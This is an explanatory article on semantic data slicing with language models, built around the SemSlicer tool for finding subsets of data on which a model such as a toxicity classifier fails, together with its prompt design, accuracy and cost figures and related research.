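# Semantic data slicing: how Christian Kästner and colleagues use language models to find systematic model failures

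## What a data slice is, and why average accuracy is not enough

Semantic data slicing is a way to find where a machine learning model fails. A developer names a kind of input in a word or phrase, a language model picks the matching examples out of a dataset, and the developer measures how the model under test does on those examples alone. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Chenyang Yang, Yining Hong, Grace Lewis, Tongshuang Wu and Christian Kästner introduced a tool for this called SemSlicer. Lewis was at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the other four were at Carnegie Mellon University. The team presented the work at ASE, a conference on automated software engineering, in Sacramento on 31 October 2024.

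Their running example is a toxicity classifier, a model that reads online comments and flags the abusive ones. Its developer looks through some of its mistakes and notices a few harmless comments that mention Muslims. The classifier may have learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of abuse, or the developer may just have happened to open those comments first. The developer can't tell which from a few mistakes or from the classifier's overall score.

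To settle it, the developer needs a slice, which is a subset of the dataset whose examples share a stated characteristic. Here, the slice is the comments related to Muslims. The slicing criterion is the word, phrase or description that defines which examples belong, here "Muslim". The slicing function is the procedure that takes a comment and returns yes or no. After running the function on the whole dataset, the developer can compare the classifier's task accuracy (how often it judges toxicity correctly) on the slice with its task accuracy overall.

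Some invented numbers show why the overall figure is so little help. Suppose the dataset holds 10,000 comments, of which 200, or 2%, concern Muslims. The classifier is right on 95% of the other 9,800 and on only 60% of the 200. Its overall accuracy is then

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95% = 94.3%.

If the classifier had handled the 200 comments as well as the rest, its overall accuracy would have been 95%. A 35-point drop on this group lowers the average by only 0.7 points because the group makes up 2% of the data. Even if the classifier got all 200 wrong, it would still score 93.1%.

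The size of a slice also affects how precisely the developer can estimate accuracy. An accuracy of 60% measured on 200 comments is fairly precise. If the developer had found only 20 such comments and the model had gotten 12 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A slicing function that misses most of the relevant comments therefore makes the estimate less precise, and may also bias it if the comments it misses differ from those it finds.

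### Why one wrong answer is not a bug

Kästner argues that developers should care about a model's error rate because people use machine learning where they cannot state the rules, and they accept from the start that the model will get some inputs wrong. By contrast, a function that returns the day after a given date has a specification that fixes the right answer for every valid input. A single wrong date is therefore a bug, even if the team decides that fixing it isn't worth the money. Nobody can write such a specification for toxicity, so one misjudged comment is no reason to reject a classifier. The developer has to ask how often the model makes mistakes and on which kinds of input.

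Software engineers distinguish verification, checking a program against its specification, from validation, checking whether the program or the specification meets people's actual needs. Kästner holds that evaluating a model is validation because there is no specification to check it against. He also thinks that learning a model from data is more like requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system should do, than like writing code. Yang and colleagues cite his 2020 blog essay, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*, for the point that a single model mistake is not a bug.

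In Kästner's view, developers should also choose slices based on the product's requirements. He observes that in practice they tend to slice by whatever fields the dataset has, such as a patient's age and gender. The maker of a voice assistant may earn more from shopping commands than from questions about the weather, so it should know how well the model handles shopping. A hospital may care most about a rare cancer that needs rapid treatment. The dataset may have no field that identifies shopping commands or the rare cancer, and Kästner concedes that building such a slice can then take substantial effort, whether developers do it by hand or build a classifier for it.

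He compares slicing to equivalence class testing, an old technique in which a tester splits the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tries an input from each. For the date function, days 1 to 27 of a month can form one group, while 28, 29, 30 and 31 each need their own. Slices divide a model's inputs in much the same way, though a developer would learn almost nothing from a single comment per slice. Yang and colleagues add that a software tester welcomes any input that breaks the program, however odd, whereas the examples in a slice should come from the distribution of inputs that practitioners care about.

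### Forming a suspicion and checking it

Yang and colleagues divide quality assurance for models into two stages, hypothesize and validate. In error analysis, a developer forms a hypothesis by reading through mistakes and looking for a common thread, as in the running example. Auditors and red-teamers (people who try to provoke failures on purpose) also form suspicions about what went wrong, whether or not they write them down. A team can also work from the top down by deriving expectations from requirements, but Yang and colleagues consider this less common in current practice.

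The second stage needs more examples than the ones that raised the suspicion. A developer can write new ones or have a machine generate them, which gives control over their content but makes them somewhat less realistic. Slicing instead finds relevant examples in existing data, such as a test set or recent production traffic. The developer of the toxicity classifier would gather all the comments about Muslims, including those the classifier handled correctly, and compute its accuracy on them.

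### What automatic discovery can and cannot supply

A separate line of research, called slice discovery, tries to automate the first stage. An algorithm searches for groups of examples on which a model does badly, with no criterion given beforehand. In *Slice Finder*, Chung, Whang and colleagues (2018) presented an early tool of this kind, which looks for groups that are large, problematic and easy for a person to interpret. According to *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), a second paper on the tool, it can search by training a decision tree or by working through a lattice of slices, a structure that links broad groups to the narrower ones inside them. It also controls false discoveries.

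Early methods of this type often relied on metadata that someone had to record. Later methods mostly use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each example so that similar examples lie close together, and look there for clusters with many errors. These clusters don't come with names. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods get the names from a second model, whose descriptions may have little to do with why the first model failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a lesion, and then derive the answer from those concepts. CB-SLICE selects the concepts that most affect the model's answers on misclassified examples, clusters those examples by their scores on the selected concepts, and labels each cluster with the concepts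 that most determine which examples are in it. This ties the explanation to the model's own workings, but it requires a concept bottleneck model, which the developer in the running example probably didn't build.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, come closer to that developer's situation. Working with toxicity data, they ask a person whether selected examples belong to a slice, and a small classifier learns from the answers to recognise the rest. On a slice of comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, their best version reached 85.8% accuracy in recognising members after using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. The classifier is effectively a slicing function, but it is built from labelled examples, while SemSlicer starts from a phrase.

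*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds fine-grained contexts in which one language model predicts text better than another, such as the "were" in "if you were". Tjuatja and Neubig present the method as a way to discover hypotheses, which a developer can then explore with other evaluation tools.

A user study by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed how much that further step matters. The researchers gave 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object detection model had done badly. Two discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had produced 40 of the groups, and another 20 were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, participants described where they thought the model failed. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's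 accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs to check, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors, and only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions of the two algorithms' slices overall (61%). For three-quarters of those slices, the three people who saw the same photographs did not all give the same description.

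The toxicity classifier can illustrate the likely reason. Suppose it errs on 5% of comments everywhere, including 10 of the 200 about Muslims. An algorithm that searches for clusters of errors may return just those ten. Because they share an obvious theme and the classifier got every one wrong, a developer who reads them will conclude that it performs poorly on the topic. Yet it is right on 95% of the full 200, the same as elsewhere. Yang and colleagues discuss this objection that a model that is weak on a discovered slice may not be weak on the complete concept. They regard discovery as a complement to their tool, SemSlicer, which can check the hypotheses that discovery produces. The study by Johnson and colleagues involved a small group of students and a single image model, so its percentages may not carry over to text. But the selection effect doesn't depend on images, and it can mislead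 a person who reads through errors by hand just as much.

A slice can also have a high error rate by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, point out that someone who examines many candidate patterns and reports the strongest will often report one that arose by chance. Their procedure, JANUS, shuffles the labels that mark who is in a slice to see how large a gap luck alone can produce, then requires any surviving pattern to reappear on examples set aside at the start. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing discovery method found groups with high error rates, while JANUS confirmed none of the patterns Repantis and colleagues had chosen to test. This is only weak evidence that those patterns aren't real, because their simulations showed that with samples of 150 and 115 questions, JANUS would confirm a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the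 time.

Stating the criterion in advance protects a developer from much of this, but not all of it. Someone who tests forty criteria at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if no slice is weak. The mistakes that first suggested the criterion "Muslim" also should not count as evidence that the slice is weak.

### Where keywords run out

Programmatic slicing selects data using existing fields or simple code, such as a keyword search. For comments about Muslims, Yang and colleagues give the pattern "muslim|islam", which matches any comment containing either string. It misses a comment that calls for banning immigrants with religious ties to Saudi Arabia, and another about Turkey's decline under its ruling party, the AKP. SemSlicer, which asks a language model whether a comment is about Muslims, included both. The first is about Muslims, though it doesn't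 use the word. The second is more debatable, since a reader could fairly call it a comment on Turkish politics, and a developer would have to decide whether it is relevant to the problem they suspect.

A longer list of words helps only up to a point. For hotel reviews that discuss location, the authors found that searching for "location" retrieved about 6% of the relevant reviews. After seeing the correct labels for 30% of the reviews, they wrote a longer pattern with phrases such as "far from" and "close to", which retrieved 65%. They concluded that keyword search was too poor a baseline to include in their main evaluation. This conclusion rests heavily on one criterion, and people describe location in many ways, while religious and ethnic groups have names. Zhang and colleagues found that their classifiers learned slices such as "female" and "christian" from a few hundred labels but had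 far more trouble with slices defined by readers' reactions. They attributed the difference to the shared vocabulary of the identity slices, so "Muslim" may well be one of the easier slices to find by keyword.

Yang and colleagues looked at how developers slice data in the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations that has slicing built in. They found 17 kinds of slicing criteria, almost all of which relied on existing labels or a little code. Their counts are grouped by method below.

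| How developers made the slices | Kinds of criteria | Frequency | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels already in the dataset | 5 | 124 | subject domain, task, language |
| Simple computation | 6 | 109 | text length, number of answer choices |
| Pattern matching | 5 | 46 | "what" or "how" questions, use of a given code library |
| Machine learning | 1 | 3 | topic |

Kästner and colleagues read this as strong evidence that missing features confine developers to easy slices. But the count shows only what people did, and they may have wanted nothing more. Text length is worth examining in its own right, and the developers behind popular public projects on an evaluation platform are not a sample of developers trying to find a fault in a product. One result does support the researchers' reading. The most frequent criterion was subject domain, with values such as virology and philosophy, so developers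 freely sliced by meaning where the data was already labelled.

Yang and colleagues also draw evidence from failures that researchers have thought worth investigating. In 2018, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues listed eight error hypotheses for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Yang and colleagues consider four of them hard to capture in code, including the hypothesis that sentence pairs relying on real-world knowledge are difficult. They say the same of 32 of the 41 tests in CheckList, a 2020 test suite for language models that Wu co-wrote. One of those tests checks whether a model gives more weight to a writer's own opinion than to opinions the writer reports from other people, which no keyword can distinguish.

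This is better evidence of demand than the ZenoHub count, since people wrote test data or paid annotators to study such behaviour. However, the authors themselves judged what is hard to program, and not every item on these lists would make a useful slice. They also cite 15 kinds of mistranslation, including translations that change factuality. A slice on that criterion would consist of errors by definition, so its size would be worth knowing, but the model's low accuracy on it would be uninformative.

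### Slices as regression tests

A developer who has found a weak slice will want to monitor it. In ordinary software, teams rerun regression tests after every change to check that nothing that used to work has broken. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked what such a test should look like for an application built on somebody else's language model, which the provider may replace without notice. They ran four toxicity prompts on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family and treated each pair of models as a possible update.

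Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. If each of those counted as a failed test, the suite would never pass. Overall accuracy, by contrast, is too lenient a test. In 87.9% of the cases where it rose, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong. One update improved a prompt's accuracy by 7.7% on a set of general web comments, but 1.8% of the previously correct predictions became wrong.

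The losses were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub but 90% of the regressions. Abuse aimed at code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions and 33.3% of the regressions among them. Ma and colleagues therefore propose to define each test over a slice, and to let it fail only when a measure such as accuracy changes by more than a set threshold. Their figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, because only 16 of the 74 toxic discussions contained abuse aimed at code. They could form these slices only because earlier researchers had labelled the discussions by hand, and they note that many datasets have no such labels.

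Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, start from the same two complaints, that one failure means little and an overall score hides too much. They test agents that repair software faults, where each run takes time and money. CASPER first uses the old version's results and logs to group test cases on which the agent behaved alike and mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, it runs a few representatives of each group, estimates from the new logs which groups have got worse, and ranks the groups so that developers can run the most suspect ones first. It beat a random order on every dataset and at every testing budget they tried, though a random order is a weak baseline. CASPER may save a team many runs, but it takes no slicing criterion from the developer, so it cannot guarantee that a particular requirement, such as fair treatment of comments about Muslims, will have its own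 slice.

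## How SemSlicer turns a phrase into a slice

SemSlicer is a Python library. A developer gives it a slicing criterion, a dataset and some settings. It first builds a prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do, and then runs that prompt on every example in the dataset. A strong, expensive model (the teacher) can help build the prompt, while a smaller, cheaper one (the student) labels the data. The student and the finished prompt form the slicing function, which the developer can reuse on new data.

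### Writing the question

The developer of the toxicity classifier starts by typing "Muslim". SemSlicer can put the word into a fixed template, "Is the text related to {concept}?", which gives "Is the text related to Muslim?" The question is slightly ungrammatical, but Yang and colleagues found that the template works very well for many criteria. The template is less suited to longer descriptions, so SemSlicer can also ask a language model to write the question. In the prompt, SemSlicer states that a user wants to find a subset of a dataset that matches a goal, gives the goal, and asks for only a classification question.

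Either way, SemSlicer adds "Answer ONLY yes or no", then the comment to be judged, then the cue "Answer:". This prompt already works as a slicing function, so a developer in a hurry can stop here.

Users can improve a question by having a model refine it, editing it by hand, or doing both. For automatic refinement, SemSlicer gives the model the question, describes it as an instruction that "does not perform well", and requests suggestions and a revised version. This wording is part of a fixed template, so the model receives it even if the question already works perfectly. SemSlicer adds only the question to the template, so the model has no list of mistakes to work from.

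A developer can supply what the model lacks by rewriting the question, for example as "Does the text discuss Muslims or Islam, including indirect references to Muslim groups or countries?" Nothing else in the prompt changes. The new wording makes clear that a comment about immigrants with religious ties to Saudi Arabia belongs in the slice, which the word "Muslim" alone left unclear.

### Adding examples

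SemSlicer can also demonstrate the task by adding a few example comments and their answers to the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Yang and colleagues used eight examples, which SemSlicer has to pick from a dataset where nobody has labeled which comments are about Muslims.

Picking at random usually fails for a small slice. The comments in the running example come from CivilComments, a public dataset in which crowdworkers recorded the groups that each comment mentions. In the 6,000 comments that Yang and colleagues sampled from it, 1.2%, or about 72, concerned Muslims. The chance that eight random comments include none of them is

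0.988⁸ ≈ 0.91.

Nine times out of ten, all eight of the student's examples would show what to leave out. The developer would need 58 random examples for a 50% chance of including at least one comment about Muslims.

SemSlicer's alternative is diversity sampling. It converts each comment into an embedding, groups the embeddings with k-means into as many clusters as it needs examples, and takes one comment from each cluster. This prevents all eight examples from being about, say, local taxes. But the clusters reflect the dataset's main topics, regardless of the criterion. Suppose all 72 comments about Muslims landed in a cluster of 500 comments on religion. A random pick from that cluster would be about Muslims only 14% of the time, not much better than the 9% chance of getting one by picking all eight at random.

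SemSlicer then labels the eight comments by running the short prompt, without examples, on either the student or the teacher. Suppose one of the eight is the comment about Saudi Arabia, and the student would answer "no". If the student labels the examples, its mistake goes into the prompt as an example to follow. If the teacher labels them and answers "yes", the prompt shows the student that indirect references count. Yang and colleagues describe this as distilling the teacher's knowledge into the student, though the student's parameters don't change. Instead, SemSlicer includes the teacher's eight answers in the student's prompt for each new comment. Using the teacher adds little expense because it labels only eight comments, but any mistakes it makes also go into the prompt.

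The prompt now contains the question, the instruction to answer yes or no, eight comments with their answers, and a space for the next comment. In the prompt Yang and colleagues published, the answer is "yes" for a comment about "hardline Muslims" and "no" for one that calls Christmas a pagan festival.

If nearly all the answers are the same, SemSlicer can ask a language model to write extra comments for which the rarer answer is correct. It shows the model some of the sampled comments so that the new ones resemble the real data. Without the extra comments, the student may have no example of a "yes", and a one-sided prompt can also bias it towards "no". Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3, an early large language model, was biased towards the most common answer in its examples and towards the answer that came last. When three positive film reviews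 preceded a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled almost 90% of new reviews negative.

Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples removes the first bias but not the effect of order. The student model in the 2024 study had extra training in following instructions, so it may be less biased than GPT-3 was. Synthetic comments slightly lowered slicing accuracy on average in the study, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the comments were too unrealistic.

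### Why the student gives one-word answers

Once the prompt is complete, the student model labels every comment in the dataset "yes" or "no", and the comments labeled "yes" form the slice.

Language models often do better on hard problems when asked to write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes helped with slicing too, but they left it out because it is slow. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the time it takes is proportional to the answer's length. A hundred tokens of reasoning for each of 6,000 comments would add 600,000 tokens to a single slice.

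Other research suggests that they gave up little. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains from reasoning in maths and logic, but much smaller ones elsewhere. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested seven prompting strategies with ten models on text classification. Ordinary chain-of-thought typically added 1% to 3% on the larger models. Many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens, and the more elaborate ones sometimes made results worse, especially on small models.

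Neither study tested slicing. Linking a comment about Turkey's ruling party to Muslims requires an inference, so reasoning might help more with such comments than with the average one.

### The models in the 2024 study

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview to build prompts and flan-t5-xxl, an open model with 11 billion parameters, to label the data. They also tried using flan-t5-xxl to label the eight examples. Temperature, in the table below, controls how random a model's output is.

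| Job | Model | Temperature | Calls per criterion for 6,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write or refine the question | gpt-4-turbo-preview | 1 | a few at most |
| Label the examples | gpt-4-turbo-preview or flan-t5-xxl | 0 | 8 |
| Write synthetic examples | gpt-4-turbo-preview | 1 | a few at most |
| Label the dataset | flan-t5-xxl | 0 | 6,000 |

The last column shows why the work is divided between models. The first three jobs need only a handful of calls to a better model, but using one for the last job would raise the price of 6,000 calls.

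Newer models have long superseded both. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-turbo-preview on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so nobody can rerun the prompt-building steps exactly. OpenAI suggested GPT-5 as one replacement, but the original version of that model is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anyone can still run flan-t5-xxl, which gives the same answer to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.

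SemSlicer lets developers choose other models, but a new student model may put different comments in the slice. The toxicity classifier's accuracy on "Muslim" could then change even though the classifier is the same. A team that uses the slice as a regression test on a fixed dataset can avoid this by saving the list of comments instead of recomputing it.

### Four things to trade off

Yang and colleagues designed the options around four quantities: slicing accuracy, latency (how long the developer waits), human effort and computation. No setting is best on all four. A larger student is usually more accurate, but it is slower and needs more computing power. Examples in the prompt also tend to raise accuracy, but they add eight comments to the input for every comment the student labels. Editing the question by hand takes the developer's time.

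The right balance between human effort and computation depends on the task. A developer who is chasing a fault in the toxicity classifier wants a slice quickly, and can put some effort into the wording because they will be looking at the slice, rewording the question and trying again anyway. A team that checks every release of the classifier on dozens of slices can let the slicing run overnight but has no time to polish dozens of questions, so it will prefer to use computation on examples labelled by a teacher.

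### One pass per criterion

SemSlicer needs a separate prompt and a separate pass through the data for each criterion. The prompt for "Muslim", for example, doesn't check whether a comment concerns women. The number of calls is therefore the number of criteria multiplied by the number of rows. Eight criteria take 48,000 calls on 6,000 comments and would take eight million on a million comments.

One advantage of separate passes is that a comment can belong to several slices. A comment about a Muslim woman's headscarf belongs in both "Muslim" and "female". The developer can find the overlap without calling the language model again, by keeping the comments that got a "yes" both times. But a mistake on that comment counts against both slices, so poor results on two slices may have a single cause.

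Database researchers face the same problem with the "semantic filter", an operation that keeps the rows of a table that fit a description. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes existing systems that run a cheap model on every row and send the uncertain rows to a stronger one. These systems use the stronger model on the rows that are hard for the cheap one, whereas SemSlicer uses its teacher model only on the eight examples. This approach works badly, however, when the cheap model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right, and it still takes at least one model call per row.

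Hou and colleagues avoid this by clustering the rows in advance, asking a language model about a sample from each cluster, and giving the other rows the answer that wins the vote. If the sampled answers are too divided, the method clusters those rows again or, as a last resort, asks the model about each one. It made 1.28 to 355 times fewer model calls than earlier methods, with comparable accuracy. The method could miss most of a small slice. If the 72 comments about Muslims are scattered across large clusters, the vote in each cluster will be "no" and most of the 72 will be left out.

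### Prompts without an answer key

SemSlicer's refinement step resembles automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program writes several versions of a prompt, scores them and builds on the best. Most such methods score a prompt on examples with known answers, as Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. The developer of the toxicity classifier has comments labelled for toxicity, but not for whether they concern Muslims. If the comments had those labels, the developer could make the slice without SemSlicer.

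SemSlicer therefore has no way to check whether a new question it proposes is better than the old one. Yang and colleagues found that questions written or revised by a model alone sometimes raised slicing accuracy and sometimes lowered it. They could measure this only because their test datasets had slice labels. They also tried several ways of choosing prompts or examples without labels, such as preferring examples the model was confident about, and saw little or no consistent improvement.

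Newer methods replace the labels with a judge model. Wu and colleagues have the judge compare the outputs of two prompts and pick the better one. Their method beat other label-free approaches on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a geometry task, however, the judge was barely better than chance at identifying the correct answer until they switched to a stronger model. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) also uses a judge, and it did almost as well without labels as with them on six of nine tasks.

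A judge of this kind could probably catch plain slicing mistakes, such as a comment about Christmas in the "Muslim" slice. It is less useful for the comment about Turkey's ruling party. Two prompts may produce different labels for that comment because the criterion is vague, and using a stronger model doesn't reveal what the developer meant by it.

The developer does know, but reading a few results and rewording the prompt is less reliable than it feels. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write prompts that rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, without labelled examples to check against. After four revisions, nine participants' prompts agreed better with their own later judgements than their first attempts had, ten agreed less well, and one was unchanged. Six of the ten participants who had 50 tweets to review in each round finished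 with a better prompt, compared with three of the ten who had 10. The groups were small, and five-point sentiment is more subjective than whether a comment concerns Muslims. Still, He and colleagues advise labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting, which takes an afternoon at most.

When a criterion is rare, it is more useful for the developer to label items that SemSlicer selected than a random sample. A random 100 of the 6,000 comments would include about one on Muslims, and 30% of the time would include none. Reading 50 of the comments that SemSlicer selected gives a fair idea of how many of its selections are about Muslims.

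The comments it missed are harder to find. If it rejected 5,900 comments, including 36 of the 72 about Muslims, a random 50 of the rejected comments would contain none of those 36 about 74% of the time, and the developer might conclude that nothing was missing. Looking where mistakes are likely works better, for example at rejected comments that contain "muslim" or "islam", or at those on which the teacher and the student disagree. This can turn up mistakes but can't show how many remain. If the developer then rewrites the question, they need to label fresh comments to check whether the new version is better.

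## How accurate and how costly the slices were

Nobody had built a benchmark for semantic slicing, so Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on 26 ground-truth slices from four datasets made for other purposes, in which somebody had already recorded what each example was about. They gave SemSlicer each criterion and the text, then compared the slice it returned with the recorded one.

| Dataset | Examples | Slices | Source of the ground truth | Main weakness |
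|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a hate speech test suite | 3,728 | 7 groups, such as women | Synthetic sentences, each about a chosen group | Unrealistic text |
| AdaTest, hotel reviews | 196 | 6 topics, such as price | Synthetic examples, each on a chosen topic | Unrealistic text, very few examples |
| Amazon product reviews | 6,000 (sample) | 5 categories, such as books | The shop's product categories | Overlapping categories |
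| CivilComments | 6,000 (sample) | 8 groups, such as Muslims | Crowdworkers' labels | Mistakes and differences of opinion |

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) generated most of the sentences in *HateCheck* from templates such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group. The group labels are therefore almost free of error, but the sentences average nine words and usually name the group. AdaTest's labels are just as accurate, but its "pool" slice has only about 12 examples, so a single one can move the score by five points. Amazon's categories are less reliable because a review of running shoes could belong under clothing or sports. Yang and colleagues consider the CivilComments slices the most realistic of the four, but also noisy.

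### Reading an F1 score

Kästner and colleagues score each slice by F1 because most slices are small. Only about 72 comments in the CivilComments sample are about Muslims, so a slicing function that always answered "no" would be right 98.8% of the time, but its F1 would be zero.

Suppose instead that SemSlicer selects 92 comments, and 60 of them are among the 72. Then

precision = 60 / 92 = 65.2%,

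recall = 60 / 72 = 83.3%,

F1 = 2 × 0.652 × 0.833 / (0.652 + 0.833) = 73.2%.

The best automatic version of SemSlicer scored 73.1% on this slice. Yang and colleagues don't report the precision and recall behind that figure, which matters because very different slices can have the same score. For example, a slice of 42 comments, all correct, would score 74% while missing 30 of the 72.

Large slices also have a higher baseline F1. Books make up 61.4% of the Amazon sample, so answering "yes" to every review gives an F1 of 76%. Doing the same for the "Muslim" slice gives 2%.

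### What raised and lowered the scores

F1 averaged 63.0% across the 26 slices with the plain template, 71.6% with the best automatic version, and 75.9% when a person also edited the question. The paper's text once gives the last figure as 75.6%, but the individual slice scores average 75.9%. The figures below are F1 in percent, except the cost, which is for one slice of 6,000 comments.

| Version of SemSlicer | HateCheck | AdaTest | Amazon | CivilComments | All slices | Cost |
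|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 83.4 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 44.2 | 63.0 | $0.26 |
| Template, random examples, student labels | 84.1 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 69.9 | $1.68 |
| Template, diverse examples, student labels | 80.8 | 77.2 | 64.9 | 57.5 | 69.7 | $1.68 |
| Template, diverse examples, teacher labels | 85.4 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 56.8 | 71.6 | $1.69 |
| The same, plus synthetic examples | 85.0 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 51.4 | 68.9 | $1.70 |
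| Model-written question, no examples | 90.1 | 54.1 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 62.6 | $0.26 |
| Template revised by a model, no examples | 72.5 | 53.2 | 69.9 | 42.1 | 58.2 | $0.26 |
| Human-edited question, no examples | 92.2 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 48.1 | 71.9 | $8.13 |
| Human-edited question, teacher-labelled examples | 88.6 | 85.3 | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.9 | $9.56 |

Scores varied widely around these averages. With the plain template, SemSlicer scored 95.9% on "price" in AdaTest but 12.3% on "male" in CivilComments, and no version scored above 32.3% on "male". Scores for the same criterion also varied by dataset. On "Muslim", the plain template scored 97.7% in HateCheck, where most sentences name the group, and 60.9% in real comments.

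Adding examples to the prompt raised the average by about seven points, nearly all of it on AdaTest and CivilComments. Having the teacher label the examples added another 1.9 points. Much of that came from one slice, "trans" in HateCheck, which rose from 78.3% to 95.1%, while the CivilComments average fell slightly. Choosing diverse examples instead of random ones made almost no difference overall. Synthetic examples lowered the average by 2.7 points. They lowered "male" from 29.8% to 5.1%, though they helped "Muslim" in the same dataset.

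Human editing brought the largest gain, 8.9 points when the prompt had no examples and 4.3 when it did. One author wrote a description of each slice and then corrected the model's revised question. An ordinary developer may be worse at this than someone who helped design the tool. Even the author's editing lowered the score for the "male" slice from 29.8% to 10.9% when the prompt included examples.

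Questions written or revised by a model alone gave inconsistent results. Model-written questions raised the score for "immigrant" in HateCheck from 80.0% to 94.5% but lowered it for "room" in AdaTest from 59.3% to 15.4%. When a model revised the template question for "price", the score fell from 95.9% to 24.4%.

The scores also depend partly on chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the version with model-written questions five times on HateCheck, and the F1 of a single slice varied by up to 14 points between runs, while the average over the seven slices varied by up to 3.5. They didn't repeat the versions that pick examples, where a different choice of eight comments could also change the result, so the 1.9-point difference from teacher labels could be partly chance. The gain from human editing is less likely to be chance, since it appears in all four datasets, with or without examples.

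### Were the crowdworkers wrong?

Yang and colleagues trace the low CivilComments scores mainly to low precision. They sampled 40 comments from the slices "male", "female", "homosexual" and "christian" that the best automatic version had selected but the crowdworkers had not. They judged that 24 of the 40 did belong, including some that mentioned "Pride" or "scripture". They conclude that SemSlicer is comparable to human annotators and sometimes surpasses them.

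A correction of that size would change the scores greatly. About 150 comments in the sample are labeled "male". If SemSlicer found all of them, its score of 29.8% means it selected about 860 comments, of which 710 count as mistakes. If 60% of those 710 really belonged in the slice, precision would rise from 17% to 67%.

But then the slice would hold nearly 580 comments, and the crowdworkers would have overlooked three-quarters of them. More likely, the crowdworkers and the language model were answering different questions. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers record which identities a comment refers to. SemSlicer uses a template to ask a language model whether the text is "related to" the criterion. A comment about a church is related to Christianity even if it mentions no Christians.

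Missing labels may also have lowered some of the scores. Borkan and colleagues collected identity labels for only 450,000 of their nearly two million comments, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether their 6,000 comments came from that labeled subset. If they sampled the whole dataset and treated a missing label as "no", some of SemSlicer's correct answers would count as errors. This can't have affected every group equally. If under a quarter of the comments about Muslims had labels, a perfect slice would score below 40%, but SemSlicer reached 82.0% on "Muslim" with human editing.

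The check is weak evidence that SemSlicer is more accurate than people. SemSlicer's developers judged the comments themselves, and with only 40 comments the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. They also examined only false positives, so they did not see the mistakes SemSlicer made when it rejected comments that crowdworkers had included.

### The missing baseline

The study compares versions of SemSlicer only with one another. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by citing their keyword searches on AdaTest's "location" slice, where recall was 0.059 for the single word and 0.65 for a longer, tuned pattern.

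The second figure is better than it sounds. If the tuned pattern picked out no wrong reviews, its F1 would be 79%. On the same slice, SemSlicer scored 49.1% with the plain template, 74.1% with student-labelled random examples and 82.7% with teacher-labelled ones. The pattern would beat the plain template if its precision was above 39%, but Yang and colleagues don't report its precision. They rightly caution that they fitted the pattern to examples they had already seen, and it also took them some work. Still, the slice has only about 33 examples, so they read only about ten, or 30%. A list of group names might do very well on HateCheck.

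Yang and colleagues also did not compare SemSlicer with stronger alternatives, such as ranking comments by how close their embeddings are to the criterion's, or training a small classifier on a few hundred hand-labeled comments. They suggest retrieval and small custom models as future ways to cut costs. Until someone tests these methods on the same 26 slices, it is unclear how much of SemSlicer's accuracy requires a language model to read every comment.

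### Cost and time in 2024

Slicing 6,000 comments cost $0.26 to $1.70 without human help and up to $9.56 with it, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. *Cost Model*, the study's online appendix, explains the estimates. Crowdworkers label about 180 comments an hour for $13, or 7.2 cents each. The human editing took about eight minutes per slice, or $7.87 at a data scientist's average pay. Yang and colleagues ran flan-t5-xxl on their own machine, so they estimated its cost from the cloud price of a similar model, Mixtral 8x7B.

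The crowdworker estimate covers one judgement per comment. Collecting five, as Röttger and colleagues did for each HateCheck sentence, would cost $2,160. The human-edited version without examples cost $8.13 and was barely more accurate than the best automatic one, which cost $1.69, so a developer with many slices would do better to pay for examples first.

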